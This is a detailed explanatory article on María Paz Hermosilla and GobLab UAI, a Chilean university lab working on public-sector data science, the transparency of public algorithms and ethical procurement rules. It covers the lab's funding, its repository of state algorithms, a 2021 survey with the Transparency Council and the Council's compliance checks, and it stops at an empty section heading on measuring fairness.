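# María Paz Hermosilla and GobLab UAI: the founding and agenda of a Chilean public innovation lab

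## How GobLab UAI was founded, what it set out to do and who pays for it

GobLab UAI is the public innovation lab of the School of Government at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez (UAI), a private university in Chile. María Paz Hermosilla, a journalist who had moved into public administration, co-founded the lab to bring data science into government. She was still signing as its director in February 2026. The lab now focuses mainly on the ethical and transparent use of public algorithms, which are automated systems, simple or complex, that support or make decisions in a public body.

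A public algorithm can be a fixed points formula that ranks families for a subsidy or an artificial intelligence model that has learned from past inspections which boats to check. Governments have used these tools to choose who receives financial aid, manage hospital waiting lists and admit children to schools, according to Indice Latam's *Ethical Algorithms*, an article on the lab's best-known project. In any of these cases, a person can be refused without an explanation. GobLab presses the state to disclose which algorithms it uses and to set ethical requirements for buying and building them. Hermosilla also wants a law that holds institutions responsible for the algorithms' effects.

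### A university lab and a government lab

A public innovation lab is a team that develops new ways of making policy or delivering public services and tests them before agencies adopt them widely. Some labs sit inside government and others outside it. The term is loose, and Galindez and Núñez observe in *What distinguishes innovation labs?* that public-sector labs have multiplied in recent years and that scholars have already proposed several ways of classifying them. In Latin America, part of the case for these labs is public demand. *Innovando para una mejor gestión*, a text on what such labs contribute, describes a young, well-connected public that wants more transparency and a say in policy. It also presents the large volumes of data from digital economies as a chance to solve policy problems that once looked insoluble.

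GobLab belongs to Adolfo Ibáñez University and is easily confused with the similarly named Laboratorio de Gobierno, which belongs to the Chilean state. Adolfo Ibáñez University (2025) lists GobLab among the programmes and networks of its School of Government, along with a doctorate and a centre for philanthropy. The Laboratorio de Gobierno was an interministerial initiative to improve services for citizens by bringing public administration and private companies together. Mediabanco (2015) reported that the economy minister, Luis Felipe Céspedes, presented its first progress on 7 May 2015. It later worked from the Ministry of Finance.

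The difference matters because GobLab has no official powers. Much of its history consists of agreements with ministries and regulators, because it needs their permission to work with them and their data and staff time to do anything useful.

### Hermosilla's route to the lab

Hermosilla studied journalism at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile, where she earned her degree. According to *María Hermosilla*, her contributor page at Governing, an American magazine on state and local government, she worked in journalism for four years as a television reporter, producer and assistant director and as a freelance correspondent for National Public Radio. She also spent five years in the non-profit and public sectors. She was chief of staff to the vice minister of energy, then led the citizen relations and information management unit at the Ministry of Public Works for two years. There she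 ran open-government projects, which aim to let the public see and use information the state holds.

She then moved to New York for a master's degree in public administration at New York University's Wagner school, which she finished in 2016. While studying, she worked as a graduate research assistant at The Governance Lab (The GovLab). The name "GobLab" closely resembles "GovLab", though neither of her American profiles explains why.

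The second of those profiles, NYU Wagner's *María Paz Hermosilla*, is an interview with her as a graduate, in which she says, "I co-founded and created GobLab from zero." The degree taught her the finance, strategic planning, budgeting and human resources she needed to run a new organisation. Courses in data science, design thinking and participatory policymaking gave the lab several of its methods, and the contacts she made at NYU helped her find partners abroad.

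GobLab UAI appears to have been founded in 2017. *Data Justice Stories* (2022), a collection of cases from the Alan Turing Institute, the British national institute for data science and artificial intelligence, gives that date. The lab was a partner in the project behind the collection, so the date probably came from the lab itself. The word "co-founded" implies at least one other founder, but Hermosilla names nobody, and who else founded the lab remains unknown.

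### Data science first

Hermosilla told NYU Wagner that the lab's mission was "to improve the public sector through data science". In practice, that meant finding usable patterns and predictions in records that agencies already held. The Alan Turing Institute's *Policy Pilot Partners* divides the lab's work into research, education and applied projects, but these overlapped. In 2019 the lab offered a course called Data Science for Public Managers. Another course at the School of Government, on how to formulate a data science project, led directly to an agreement with Sernapesca, the national fisheries service.

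That agreement is typical of the lab's work before ethics became its main focus. Claudio Báez, who directed the fisheries service in the Biobío region, formulated the first project, which was to use algorithms to detect evasion in fishing vessels' reports on their compliance with catch quotas. Rodrigo Martínez, a master's student in engineering, was to do the work as his thesis, supervised by Sebastián Moreno of the engineering faculty and working with Claudio Aracena, GobLab's data scientist. Mediabanco, which carried the university's announcement, quotes the service's director, Alicia Gallardo, as saying she wanted better risk profiles, and electronic monitoring that picked out abnormal patterns so that inspectors could go where the risk was highest.

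The arrangement was modest, with one thesis and two advisers, and the Sernapesca announcement describes a plan with no results yet. The project was also developing a public algorithm. A model that marks some boats as suspicious will sometimes be wrong, and a skipper who keeps getting inspected might reasonably ask why. Nobody raises these questions in the announcement, though the lab would later put them to the rest of the state.

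A later and much larger data project deals with childhood malnutrition. In Chile, 22.44% of children under six monitored by the public health system are overweight and another 14.06% are obese, according to Ministry of Health figures cited in *A Project to Address Childhood Malnutrition Through the Use of Data* (Hermosilla and Valdés, 2024). The project combines records on nutrition, health and social circumstances in one repository that follows children over time. The repository covers 2012 to 2022, and the team was working towards annual updates. The state partners include the Ministry of Health, the public health insurer FONASA, the Superintendence of Health, the school-aid board JUNAEB and the National Commission for Evaluation and Productivity.

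Hermosilla and Valdés write that the main obstacles were legal and administrative. The technology was affordable and fairly easy to adapt, but each transfer of data needed agreements and changed procedures, which took a long time. For example, after the health superintendence and the university signed a general collaboration agreement on 18 July 2022, the superintendence still had to approve it by formal resolution (Superintendencia de Salud, 2022). A shared goal that nobody could object to, reducing child malnutrition, helped the agencies make progress.

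To protect privacy, the team adapted the "5 Safes", a framework from official statistics that checks whether the project, people, setting, data and outputs are each safe. It includes a privacy risk assessment, and the team made the records anonymous. Hermosilla and Valdés admit that a database with names would allow more research.

By 2022 the lab had enough experience of this kind to write a handbook with the Laboratorio de Gobierno, *¿Cómo podemos desarrollar proyectos de ciencia de datos para innovar en el sector público?* ("How can we develop data science projects to innovate in the public sector?") (Carrillo, Paiva and colleagues, 2022). It is part of a government series of guides called *Permitido Innovar*, roughly "innovation allowed". Semanario Local also announced a talk by Aracena in the southern city of Osorno on transforming the state with data, open to students, academics, officials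 and decision-makers.

### How ethics moved to the centre

Hermosilla's interest in ethics predates the lab. In her second year at NYU she chaired a student group, NYU Wagner Tech, an experience she calls key to her exposure to fairness, privacy and transparency in the use of artificial intelligence. In 2019, the year of the course for public managers, the Inter-American Development Bank (BID in Spanish) published *La Gestión Ética de los Datos*, "The Ethical Management of Data". Hermosilla appeared before a committee of the Chamber of Deputies in October 2023. Her slides, *Uso responsable de inteligencia artificial en Chile*, include the publication in the lab's record of support for data science in public policy.

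Ethical Algorithms, the lab's programme to build ethical standards into the purchase and design of algorithms, began after the lab found a funder with the same interest. In late 2019 BID launched fAIr LAC to promote ethical artificial intelligence in Latin America and the Caribbean. Around the same time Hermosilla was leading talks with BID Lab, the bank's innovation arm, and the two sides decided to start with public procurement. Carolina Carrasco, a specialist at BID Lab, told Indice Latam that procurement offered a way to get the public and private sectors working together and to develop concrete tools while building capacity in ethical AI. ChileCompra, the state's procurement agency, joined in 2020. The bank approved the grant on 25 September of that year, and BID Lab and the university signed their agreement in December.

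The Inter-American Development Bank describes the grant mostly in terms of business. In *Market Opportunities for Technology Firms*, it promises a more efficient and productive public sector and openings for technology companies, chiefly startups and smaller firms. Ethics appears as something that small firms could learn to offer and the state could learn to ask for. This is a more commercial origin than one might expect for a project on fairness, but it was probably useful because it gave companies a reason to take part.

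fAIr LAC's *Chile Compra* supplies the more principled half of the reasoning. In five years, various bodies had issued more than 80 sets of guidelines for ethical AI. The guidelines converged on five broad principles and diverged on what the principles meant and how to apply them. Meanwhile few data science projects in the public sector had taken fairness, accountability and transparency into account in their design, and public tenders for decision systems did not require it. What was missing, on this view, was a way to carry out the principles already on paper. GobLab had something to offer there, and the bank names the lab's academic programmes among the foundations of the project.

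The lab's preference for the practical also shows in its work for the Alan Turing Institute. The institute had drafted guidelines on "data justice", which were long sets of questions for policymakers, developers and others about power, equity, access, identity, participation and knowledge in the use of data. GobLab, one of twelve partner organisations around the world, interviewed Chilean policymakers and developers about the guidelines and held a workshop. Its *Final Report Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (Garrido, Cotoras and colleagues, including Hermosilla, 2022) criticised the guidelines for asking many questions without making any recommendations: "As such, this document is not a guide." It also found that the academic style made the guidelines hard for practitioners to apply, and that they lacked tools, which in the lab's experience are what developers value most.

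The lab's position is clearer in some of their other objections. They thought it was a mistake to ask a company just entering the market the same questions as Facebook. They wanted the section on access to leave room for innovation rather than restrict it from the outset. They warned that people in Chile associate social justice, an idea "data justice" draws on, with the political left. One developer walked out of the workshop over a case study on Venezuela's Homeland Card, which the developer saw as a sign of Northern prejudice against the region's governments. They also noted that free software for measuring how a model treats different groups already existed, but nobody was using it in Chile. GobLab later built a tool for that purpose.

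None of this changed the mission statement. Hermosilla's biography under the 2024 article on malnutrition still describes a lab that contributes to "the transformation of the public sector through data science". The biography mentions ethics only when describing her own teaching and research.

### Who pays

Hermosilla's slides for the deputies list the funders of her applied research. ANID, Chile's National Agency for Research and Development, gave two grants through Fondef, its fund for applied research, and one for work on Covid-19. The foreign and international funders were BID, the development bank CAF, the Alan Turing Institute and Lacuna, which finances datasets for machine learning. The lab also earns money from training and consulting. The list omits amounts and the university's contribution, so it does not show how much the lab depends on any one source.

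BID Lab paid for the first phase of Ethical Algorithms. In June 2023 ANID awarded a grant for the second, which began in July and was due to run until 2025. BID then ceased to be a formal participant, although Carrasco said that the bank would go on supporting the work through fAIr LAC. An agency of the Chilean state thus replaced an international bank as the funder of the lab's central programme, which studies how that state behaves. A research agency has less stake in the results than a ministry that wants approval for its own software, but an outsider would still want to know about the funding.

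### Outside pressure, and the problem of studying one's clients

Álvaro Serrano Ferreira, a sociology student at the University of Chile, examined how the lab responds to the organisations around it. His thesis, *Ciencia de Datos de valor Público* (2022), compares how GobLab and the Instituto Milenio Fundamentos de los Datos (IMFD), a Chilean research institute for data science, organise work with artificial intelligence that aims to deepen democracy. He interviewed project staff and analysed official documents. He studied GobLab as a whole and one of its projects, a study of algorithmic transparency in the public sector. A poster that Serrano Ferreira (2023) presented at a congress on open government treats democracy as a matter of participation, transparency and education.

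His theory comes from the sociology of organisations. An organisation's formal structure, meaning its stated aims, internal divisions and evaluation procedures, can come to differ from the work that people actually do. Organisations in the same field also tend to become alike, which sociologists call isomorphism. Coercive pressure to become alike comes from those an organisation depends on, such as a funder or a lawmaker, and normative pressure comes from the standards of a profession.

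Serrano found a tension at GobLab between the democratic aims in its formal structure and others that emerged during its work. Dealings with other organisations had helped shape the lab's objectives and internal organisation, and it had conformed to coercive and normative pressure. The IMFD had instead responded to coercive pressure with informal strategies that let it meet the demands and continue its own work.

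The finding is less damaging than it may sound, because "conformity" in this vocabulary would cover a lab that adopts a funder's reporting rules or a profession's standards for data protection. The evidence also comes from inside the project, since Serrano Ferreira's summary of his method mentions interviews with project staff but none with the agencies that the lab advises or the citizens whom the algorithms affect. But the finding does fit the rest of the record. The lab's official mission was data science, its working aims moved towards transparency and ethics, and the decisive step came when a development bank had just launched an initiative on that subject. Hermosilla had already cared about the subject for years, and the bank gave her the means to act on it, on terms that also suited the bank.

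The more serious difficulty is that GobLab trains and advises the bodies it studies. *Data Justice Stories* describes the lab's technical assistance to two public agencies trying to develop decision-support algorithms, and names the Public Criminal Defender's Office as a beneficiary. The World Privacy Forum (2024) found that a unit of SUSESO, the social security regulator, served as a technical counterpart in Ethical Algorithms. Chile's finance ministry, the Ministerio de Hacienda, reported that the lab showed two of its tools to about a hundred public innovators at a meeting and invited their agencies to pilot them.

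The Social Security Institute is the most awkward case. Hermosilla told the deputies that the lab advised the institute on developing models to reduce the number of benefits that people are owed but never collect. The same pilot assessed the algorithm's impact and measured its statistical fairness, a numerical comparison of how a model's decisions or errors fall on different groups. An adviser that also takes part in the assessment is to some extent judging its own work, however honest its staff are. An agency that dislikes a finding can also decline the next agreement, which gives the lab a reason to be gentle. And agencies that volunteer for a pilot on ethics are likely to be the more careful ones, so success with them may be weak evidence of how well the work would go elsewhere.

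However, a lab that kept its distance from the agencies would see very little. They hold the data and know what the systems do, and the malnutrition project shows how much patient negotiation it takes to get access to either. Working closely with agencies has not stopped the lab from speaking critically. Hermosilla told the same deputies that 80% of the systems found in a study with the Transparency Council, which oversees the law on access to public information, were opaque. Garrido and colleagues also harshly criticized the Turing Institute while working as its partner, but this is weaker evidence, because a British institute cannot shut a Chilean lab out of Chilean ministries.

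Hermosilla's slides do not address the objection directly, but they open by disclosing her funders and official roles, including seats on the expert committee for the national AI policy and on the science ministry's advisory committee on data of public interest. A deputy who saw that page could allow for her interests when weighing her advice. Disclosure does not separate GobLab's roles as adviser and assessor, which would require someone else to audit the pilots in which it held both.

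## Algorithmic transparency: finding out which algorithms the state uses

An outsider can learn about a public algorithm if the agency publishes a description before anyone asks or answers a request for information. *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Arriagada and Garrido, 2024), a study for the intergovernmental Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), calls the first approach supply-driven and the second demand-driven. A request can cover a single system in detail, but the person asking has to know that the system exists, and the agency may refuse. Publication reaches everybody at once, but the agency chooses what to include and someone has to keep it up to date.

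Chile's Transparency Law of 2008 lets anyone ask for information that a public body holds, and the body must hand it over unless a legal ground for secrecy applies. The law also requires public bodies to post certain information on their websites, which Chileans call active transparency. Anything they post beyond that is voluntary and is called "proactive" transparency. The distinction between required and voluntary publication later determined how much force the Chilean rule on algorithms would have.

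GobLab first tried requesting information, and in 2019 it asked about seven automated systems and got complete information on one, according to Hermosilla's slides *Transparencia algorítmica y derecho de acceso a la información*. She does not name the systems or explain what the other answers lacked, and seven systems are too few to give more than a hint of how agencies in general behaved. Arriagada and Garrido report that the lab built its catalogue from public sources instead because of high costs and low response rates.

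### The repository

The Public Algorithms Repository opened in 2021 with 25 algorithms and was originally meant to promote data science. Academics at the lab admired Open Data's Impact, a New York University collection of case studies, and thought a similar collection would show Chilean officials what they could do with their data. Hermosilla got the chance to start in 2020, when an engineering student wanted a thesis topic. Transparency became a second goal later, when the team realized that gathering scattered information in one place would also help people hold the state to account.

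The repository continued to serve its first purpose. One of its staff told Arriagada and Garrido about a woman at the hospital in Melipilla who wrote to the lab about a system she wanted to build. She later met the university team that had helped another hospital create one.

The repository includes a case only if it is an automated or semi-automated decision system, a Chilean public institution is using it, and at least one source comes from the institution itself. A research assistant usually spots the system in a press release, a tender or a social media post and fills in a preliminary form. An editorial committee of volunteers meets monthly to accept the case, reject it or keep it "under observation", a category for systems that an agency has announced but not yet used. The committee includes outside researchers and officials from the Transparency Council and the Digital Government Secretariat.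 It has no written protocol and decides by agreement.

The third criterion excludes rumours, but also systems that agencies have never acknowledged. Citizens would have the most trouble discovering those systems on their own.

Each entry has about 17 fields, including the system's purpose, the institution and unit that use it, who built it, its launch date, its funding, whether it uses personal data and whether it counts as artificial intelligence. The downloadable file adds the cost. No field covers the code, how far a human controls the result or how to challenge a decision. GobLab acknowledges in its annual report for 2024, which Arriagada and Garrido quote, that the code is not usually available and that details of the technique are often missing too.

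The repository held 101 cases in late 2024. A year later, in *Algoritmos en el Estado*, the Transparency Council's president, González Bañados (2025), cited a recent study by the university that counted 117 public algorithms. The study was probably the repository's latest annual report. Some of the increase may come from better searching rather than new algorithms. In 2023 Hermosilla told the deputies that the systems turned up in every area of public policy and that 53% were declared to be artificial intelligence, so nearly half were something simpler.

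Arriagada and Garrido acknowledge weaknesses in the repository. The assistants who gather the information stay for three to six months, and each has stored and analysed it differently. Some labelled ordinary algorithms as artificial intelligence, and the team has had to correct the labels. Nobody on the original team was an expert in research methods, and one member admitted that they improvised the categories. The lab also has to find new funding for the repository every year.

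The study is based on nine interviews about repositories in Chile, the European Union and the United Kingdom, three with people who run them and six with contributors or users. Both authors work at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, and Garrido had already written a study of public algorithms with Hermosilla. Their criticisms are therefore easier to trust than their praise, such as calling the Chilean repository "a solid contribution" to transparency. They found that its main users were academics and journalists, and the team had not seriously tried to find out who else visits.

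The British register covers fewer systems than GobLab's but in more detail. In late 2024 it had nine entries, each with between 37 and 72 fields. Arriagada and Garrido list 36 kinds of information that a register could give over the life of a system, and by their count the British register covers 18 and GobLab's covers nine. The gap is widest on how the developers built and tested the model, where the British register covers six kinds and GobLab's covers one. British officials fill in the form themselves, which takes weeks and possibly months, and a central team checks it, whereas GobLab cannot require anyone to fill in a form.

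Breadth is probably the right choice for an outside lab with little money. People can't ask about a system they have never heard of, and a short entry is enough to start a request, though not to judge whether the system works well or treats people fairly. *Government automated-decision-making*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, cites Hermosilla's count of roughly 80 active repositories worldwide and similarly reports that most of them give too little information to assess how a system performs.

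### The 2021 survey

The lab's best source of new cases was the Transparency Council (Consejo para la Transparencia). *Transparencia Algorítmica*, by Council researchers Contreras Caballol and Pefaur Dendal (2020), had already collected good practices and standards for automated decisions. Unlike GobLab, the Council also had the standing to write to every public body under its supervision.

In early 2021 the two institutions sent 870 bodies an official letter asking them to fill in a spreadsheet with each system's name and purpose, the unit responsible, any personal data the system used and what the public could already read about it. Answering was voluntary. *Transparencia algorítmica en el sector público* (Garrido, Lapostol and Hermosilla, 2021) reports 285 valid replies, about a third. Of the bodies that replied, 231 said they had no such system, and the other 54 reported 219 systems.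 The team discarded more than half of these because they only stored records, took payments or did similar office work.

The number of systems left differs between documents. Arriagada and Garrido give 90. The study's text gives 92, a figure that Consejo para la Transparencia (2024) later repeated, adding that the systems belonged to 42 institutions. The percentages in the study's tables, however, fit a total of 93. For example, the 77.4% of systems that use personal data is 72 out of 93. Hermosilla's slides for the deputies give 78.3%, which is 72 out of 92, so somebody seems to have removed one entry between the two. Neither percentage fits a total of 90, which is probably a rounded number.

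All these totals also count some systems more than once. Eight bodies declared the health system Rayen, five declared another called DART, four declared SIGGE and three declared the national school admission system. Counting each of these systems once reduces the 93 entries to 77 systems, which matches the percentage the study gives for unique systems.

Hermosilla's statement that 80% of the systems were opaque comes from the same tables, where 75 of 93 systems (80.6%) had no "institutional information". A system had this information if the public body stated on its own website that the system existed and what it was for. A brief mention was enough, but press stories, tenders and suppliers' websites did not count. A determined researcher could sometimes find out a good deal about an "opaque" system from such other sources.

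That leaves 18 entries with information. Arriagada and Garrido instead say that 11 of 90 had "some form of publicly available information", which is odd because a looser test should include more systems. Counting shared systems only once might explain part of the difference. The figure of 18 is safer to use because it comes with a definition and a table.

The true number of systems was almost certainly higher than 77. Two thirds of the bodies never replied. The team checked the negative answers against public sources, then wrote back to 14 bodies whose denials contradicted what it found, and none of them responded. Some bodies with intelligence functions admitted using such systems but refused to identify them. The 80% figure is harder to correct, but agencies that answer a voluntary survey are probably more open than the rest, so the real share of websites that don't mention the systems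 would be even higher.

Garrido and colleagues also looked for answers to 13 questions about each of 12 better-documented systems, such as who built it, what it cost and whom it might harm. The questions were adapted from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute. For each system, the team found information on between four and 12 of the questions, with an average of 8.5, but it was scattered over many sites and written for different readers. Intellectual property is a common reason for withholding such information, but some agencies had explained how their systems worked without infringing it.

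### From a binding instruction to recommendations

The 2021 study ended by proposing a standard that would add algorithms to what public bodies must disclose. It described three foreign models: a law in France, a compulsory directive for federal agencies in Canada, and a voluntary charter signed by 26 agencies in New Zealand. Chile initially pursued something like the Canadian model but adopted something closer to New Zealand's.

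The Council had a preliminary proposal by April 2022, discussed it in working groups and piloted a draft with public bodies from August to October. These bodies published each system's name, version, owner and supplier, the services that used it, its logic, the personal data involved, whether it profiled people and how to complain. In October 2023, Hermosilla told the deputies that the Council was preparing binding regulation. The public consultation had still not opened, so there was no final rule in 2023.

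The rule took the form of recommendations, which the Council's board approved unanimously on 1 August 2024. Exempt Resolution 372, which contains them, is dated 12 August, and the official gazette published it on 30 August. Arriagada and Garrido mention a thorough discussion about whether to make the rule mandatory but do not report who took which position.

The contents of the pilot survived nearly intact. The recommendations cover systems that affect fundamental rights, access to services and benefits, or inspections and penalties. They leave out spreadsheets, plain databases and anything still in testing. Consejo para la Transparencia asks bodies to add an "algorithmic transparency" heading to their websites, with three parts, and to update it monthly:

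- **The systems in use:** the name, version and owner of each, any private supplier, and where to send questions or complaints.
- **Where they are used:** the service or benefit, the unit that runs it and the legal act that created it.
- **How they work:** the purpose and logic, any ranking or profiling of people, the factors that lead to a refusal, the types of personal data, the training data and any impact assessments.

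This is much more than GobLab's repository offers. An applicant who could read which factors lead to a refusal would know where to begin an appeal. But a body may write "information not available" in any field it cannot complete, and it does not have to set up a special route for complaints about an algorithm.

The heading belongs to the "proactive" part of the website, so a body can ignore it without breaking the law. But the Transparency Law requires bodies to answer requests for information, and the Council used the resolution to remind them that technical complexity is no ground for secrecy. If a body cannot explain a machine-learning system, it should say why and supply what other information it can. A body may still have grounds to withhold details if disclosing them would endanger inspections, computer security, personal data or a supplier's intellectual property.

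González Bañados has defended issuing recommendations instead of stricter rules. She argues that public bodies differ greatly in capacity, especially municipalities compared with central government, and that overly rigid rules could become declarations that nobody can carry out. Recommendations let the Council monitor how quickly bodies adopt them and amend the text as the technology changes. She hopes they will lead to an official register of public algorithms.

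### Compliance so far

In March 2025 the Council wrote to 1,254 bodies about the recommendations, and 20 in the central administration said they used automated or semi-automated decision systems. The Council then issued a guide to adoption (Consejo para la Transparencia, 2025), which Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Consejo para la Transparencia lanza guía para fortalecer la transparencia* (2025) described as gradual and voluntary, depending on each body's technological maturity.

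The results were poor. Consejo para la Transparencia's *Evaluación Transparencia Algorítmica* (2026) describes a check of websites in September 2025, a year after the recommendations appeared. Inspectors found the heading on ten sites, but seven of those bodies used it to report that they had no systems or no information. Only the Undersecretariat of Social Evaluation, the insolvency regulator and the Social Security Institute published information about their systems. The Social Security Institute is GobLab's partner in the pilot on uncollected benefits, and that partnership may have helped.

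The inspectors also posed as ordinary members of the public and sent requests to 18 central bodies that seemed to use algorithms for benefits or services. They chose the 18 partly from GobLab's repository, which is good evidence that the repository is useful to official investigators. Ten bodies reported 14 systems, though one said its system was no longer in use. Of the nine with live systems, six had no algorithmic transparency heading. The six included the electoral service, which uses a system to assign voters to polling places, and the undersecretariat responsible for the school admission algorithm.

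Five of the ten bodies that reported systems gave incomplete answers. That is better than the one complete answer in seven from the other set of requests, but the two sets covered different systems and probably different information. Two bodies withheld material, saying its release would hamper their inspections. The science undersecretariat had no documents about its "open data robot" because the ministerial team that developed it had left office in March 2022. In December 2023 the science ministry had told other agencies, in guidelines it co-signed, to inform the public about the AI tools they use.

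The housing ministry's answer shows how hard it is to keep track of the algorithms the state uses. In 2021 the ministry was listed with two systems, one for a middle-class housing subsidy and one for selecting who receives a rent benefit. When the inspectors asked about both in 2025, the housing undersecretariat replied that it had no automated decision systems. It may have retired them or understood the definition differently, and a family whose application had failed would have no easy way to tell which.

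González Bañados responded that the constitution makes the state's procedures public whether or not they involve algorithms. In Radio Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* (2026), she said that modernisation is welcome but must be understandable, explainable and open to review.

Public bodies had had only a year to adopt the practice, and the inspectors checked only a small part of the state, but the results still weaken the case for leaving publication voluntary. Limited capacity is a fair concern for a small municipality. It is much less persuasive for the six bodies that had live systems and no heading, which include the public health insurer, the consumer protection service and the social security regulator. A legal duty would not solve everything, since the United Kingdom had only nine records in late 2024 despite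 its mandate, though that mandate was recent. But the Council could seek a duty for national agencies first and let municipalities follow when they are able, which would answer most of its president's objection.

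## Ethical requirements for buying, designing and testing public algorithms

An agency can publish only what it knows about its systems. When a private firm built the system, what the agency knows depends largely on what the contract required the firm to hand over. This is one argument for starting with procurement, as Ethical Algorithms did. At the tender stage, the system does not exist yet and several companies want the work, so the agency can make documentation or a bias test a condition of winning the contract. After signing, the agency has to ask for them as extras, and the supplier can charge for them or refuse.

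Alondra Arellano, an AI adviser at the Ministry of Science, told Indice Latam that private companies are the main providers of these technologies to the public system. Public institutions had developed 19.7% of the 117 public algorithms in GobLab's count, according to *Informe nacional de Chile*, a legal report by Arancibia Madriaga and González Espina on algorithmic decisions by the state. That figure is consistent with Arellano's statement but doesn't prove it, because the breakdown sorts the other 80% by whether their funding is known, not by who built them.

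fAIr LAC hoped that the effect would spread beyond the state. Firms that learned to build accountable systems for public agencies might then do the same for private clients.

### The first phase and its partners

The first phase, which BID Lab funded, ran from December 2020 to 2023. ChileCompra developed standard tender terms. The Digital Government Division, which coordinated the state's digital policy, helped write a guide to planning projects. The Transparency Council and the lab tested the Council's draft publication rule on seven algorithms in four public bodies.

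The Ministry of Science contributed to fAIr Venture, an experimental method for assessing the ethical risks and social effects of investing in AI companies. Hermosilla's slides for the deputies describe it as a tool for startups and venture capital funds, still in preparation in October 2023. Investors can influence a company well before it bids for a public contract, but the method is voluntary, and neither Hermosilla nor Indice Latam names a fund that has used it. Indice Latam also lists Magical, a startup accelerator, as a partner without describing its contribution. An accelerator would have been a natural partner for the handbooks the lab was planning for startups, incubators and investment funds.

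The project started with training. Hermosilla (2021), in *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, reported that 40 officials from 33 public services took an eight-session course on planning projects ethically, and that some later applied for their agencies to join the project. Companies took a three-session course, and the lab certified 130 firms in the first round and 80 in the second. Three sessions can introduce the subject, but the certificates are weak evidence that a firm could carry out a bias test.

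### Deciding whether to build a system

An agency following the lab's method would begin with the planning guide, published in August 2022. The OECD's catalogue entry, *Guía Formulación ética de proyectos de ciencia de datos*, describes examples fitted to Chilean conditions and law, meant to help officials avoid discrimination, opacity and misuse of personal data. Hermosilla's slides for the deputies list six dimensions of risk to analyse at this stage: proportionality, social licence, transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and responsibility.

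Proportionality is whether the expected benefit justifies the intrusion and the risk. Social licence is whether the public would accept this use of its data. Both questions belong at the start because the right decision may be to build nothing, and the later tools can only improve a system once someone has decided to have it.

In 2021, Hermosilla cited the Allegheny Family Screening Tool as a model of good practice. The tool helps officials in a Pennsylvania county decide which reports of child maltreatment call for a home visit. She credited the county with an independent ethical review, community participation, open technical documents, an analysis of disparities and independent evaluations of both the process and the impact. Her Chilean examples had fewer good practices. DART, which screens diabetics' eye examinations, had a clinical validation study and a clear benefit, since it could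 rule out 80% of the cases without abnormalities. The school admission system had "some" good practices in how it was explained to the public.

### Two purchases and a standard contract

The lab and ChileCompra tested ethical requirements on two real purchases before they wrote the standard terms. The National Health Fund, the public insurer, wanted a model to direct its inspections and prevent fraud. According to Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in procuring AI* (2025), the Public Criminal Defender's Office wanted to measure the quality of the legal services it outsources. *Data Justice Stories* had earlier described the second project as support for intermediate hearings in criminal cases, but the tender's title refers to an external audit of favourable outcomes, which fits the later description better.

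The lab planned to help each agency write its tender, then monitor the contract with a team from several disciplines, including researchers who would observe the data scientists at work. It would also assess the ethics of each system before any field trial.

Twenty companies took part in the two tenders, so the requirements did not deter suppliers, but many were unprepared. Romina Garrido, who coordinated the work with ChileCompra, told Open Contracting Partnership that even some large companies did not know the concepts, and her team had to write guides and train them. A development bank paid for that help. An agency running an ordinary tender would have to find the expertise itself or trust the supplier's.

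ChileCompra set out the standard terms in Resolution 60 of 2022 and published them in January 2023. The Comptroller General, whose office checks the legality of government acts, had approved them. Universidad de los Andes' *Administrative Basis for the Procurement of Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Projects* describes them as mandatory model clauses that covered every stage of a system from planning to retirement. They applied to purchases for uses such as user profiling, fraud detection and predictive modelling, according to OECD's *Formato tipo de bases administrativas para la adquisición de proyectos*.

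OECD's *AI in public procurement* sums up the requirements as transparency, privacy, non-discrimination and explainability. The World Privacy Forum's report on the terms, by Kaye (2024), in *When Purchasing AI*, gives more detail:

- **Fairness and risk:** a statistical analysis, with documents that would help the agency detect bias in the training data and the model.
- **Performance:** an evaluation of the model's accuracy.
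- **Explanation:** an evaluation of the model's transparency and of the mechanisms for explaining its results.

Suppliers had to include the results of the fairness analysis in the project's deliverables. This is probably the most useful part of the arrangement, because a supplier that skipped the analysis would fail to deliver something the agency had bought.

The terms lasted about a year. In December 2023 ChileCompra revoked them, along with its other templates, to adapt them to a new procurement law. That same month it issued a non-binding directive with similar advice for every kind of purchase. The lab had originally planned the directive for August 2022, as a companion to the terms. In September 2025 ChileCompra was still updating it to match the new law. Hermosilla had promised in her 2021 slides that the guidelines would be both tested and enforceable, but Chile had enforceable guidelines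 only while the terms were in force.

### What a buyer thought of the terms

SUSESO, the social security regulator, ran two tenders while the terms were compulsory. One was for a machine-learning model to speed up medical leave claims, and the other was for an audit of a model the agency already used for claims about mental illness caused by work. Workers refused payment for medical leave can appeal to SUSESO as a last resort, and most who appeal have low incomes. About 80 people there handled around 200,000 claims in 2023.

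Rodrigo Moya, who manages both projects, told Kaye that the terms were "rigid" and put too much weight on price and competition. He would have preferred more emphasis on a supplier's experience with complex AI projects and its ability to protect data, reduce bias and explain a model. He said a cheap bidder could meet the ethical minimum and beat a better one. He also said the terms gave no guidance on how staff should work with a model's output. That is a serious gap, because an official who approves whatever the computer suggests is a greater risk to a sick worker than a missing document is.

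Moya still thought the terms had worked as an incentive. They forced suppliers to analyse impacts and document the results, and helped him explain to colleagues in other units, such as finance, why these criteria mattered. He admitted that he had needed the push himself, because deadlines and budgets leave little time for ethics.

The directive lets each agency adapt the clauses to its project, which addresses one of Moya's complaints. But the clauses are no longer compulsory, and Moya says it was compulsion that changed people's behaviour, including his own. ChileCompra could make a few duties compulsory again, such as testing for fairness and documenting the model, and let agencies decide how much weight to give price. Moya is only one official in one agency, however, and his unit was already working with GobLab, so a less interested buyer might well have treated the same requirements as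 paperwork.

### Impact assessments and the transparency sheet

An algorithmic impact assessment identifies the harm a system could do, and to whom, before the agency relies on it. GobLab carried one out with the Social Security Institute during the first phase and also tested UNESCO's ethical impact assessment there. By February 2026, GobLab offered its own impact assessment tool.

Hermosilla's 2026 slides describe the transparency sheet as a form for documenting any type of data science or AI model, with nine sections and 44 questions, which produces a PDF. The sheet is far more detailed than the lab's public repository, which has about 17 fields, and people who know the system from the inside fill it in. The Civil Service tried the sheet on a model used in competitions for senior public posts.

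The sheet can serve as internal or external documentation, so an agency may answer all 44 questions without publishing the answers. Completing it can still help the agency, because an official who has to record where the training data came from may find that no one there knows, but the public learns nothing from it until the agency releases the document.

### Measuring fairness, and choosing what to measure

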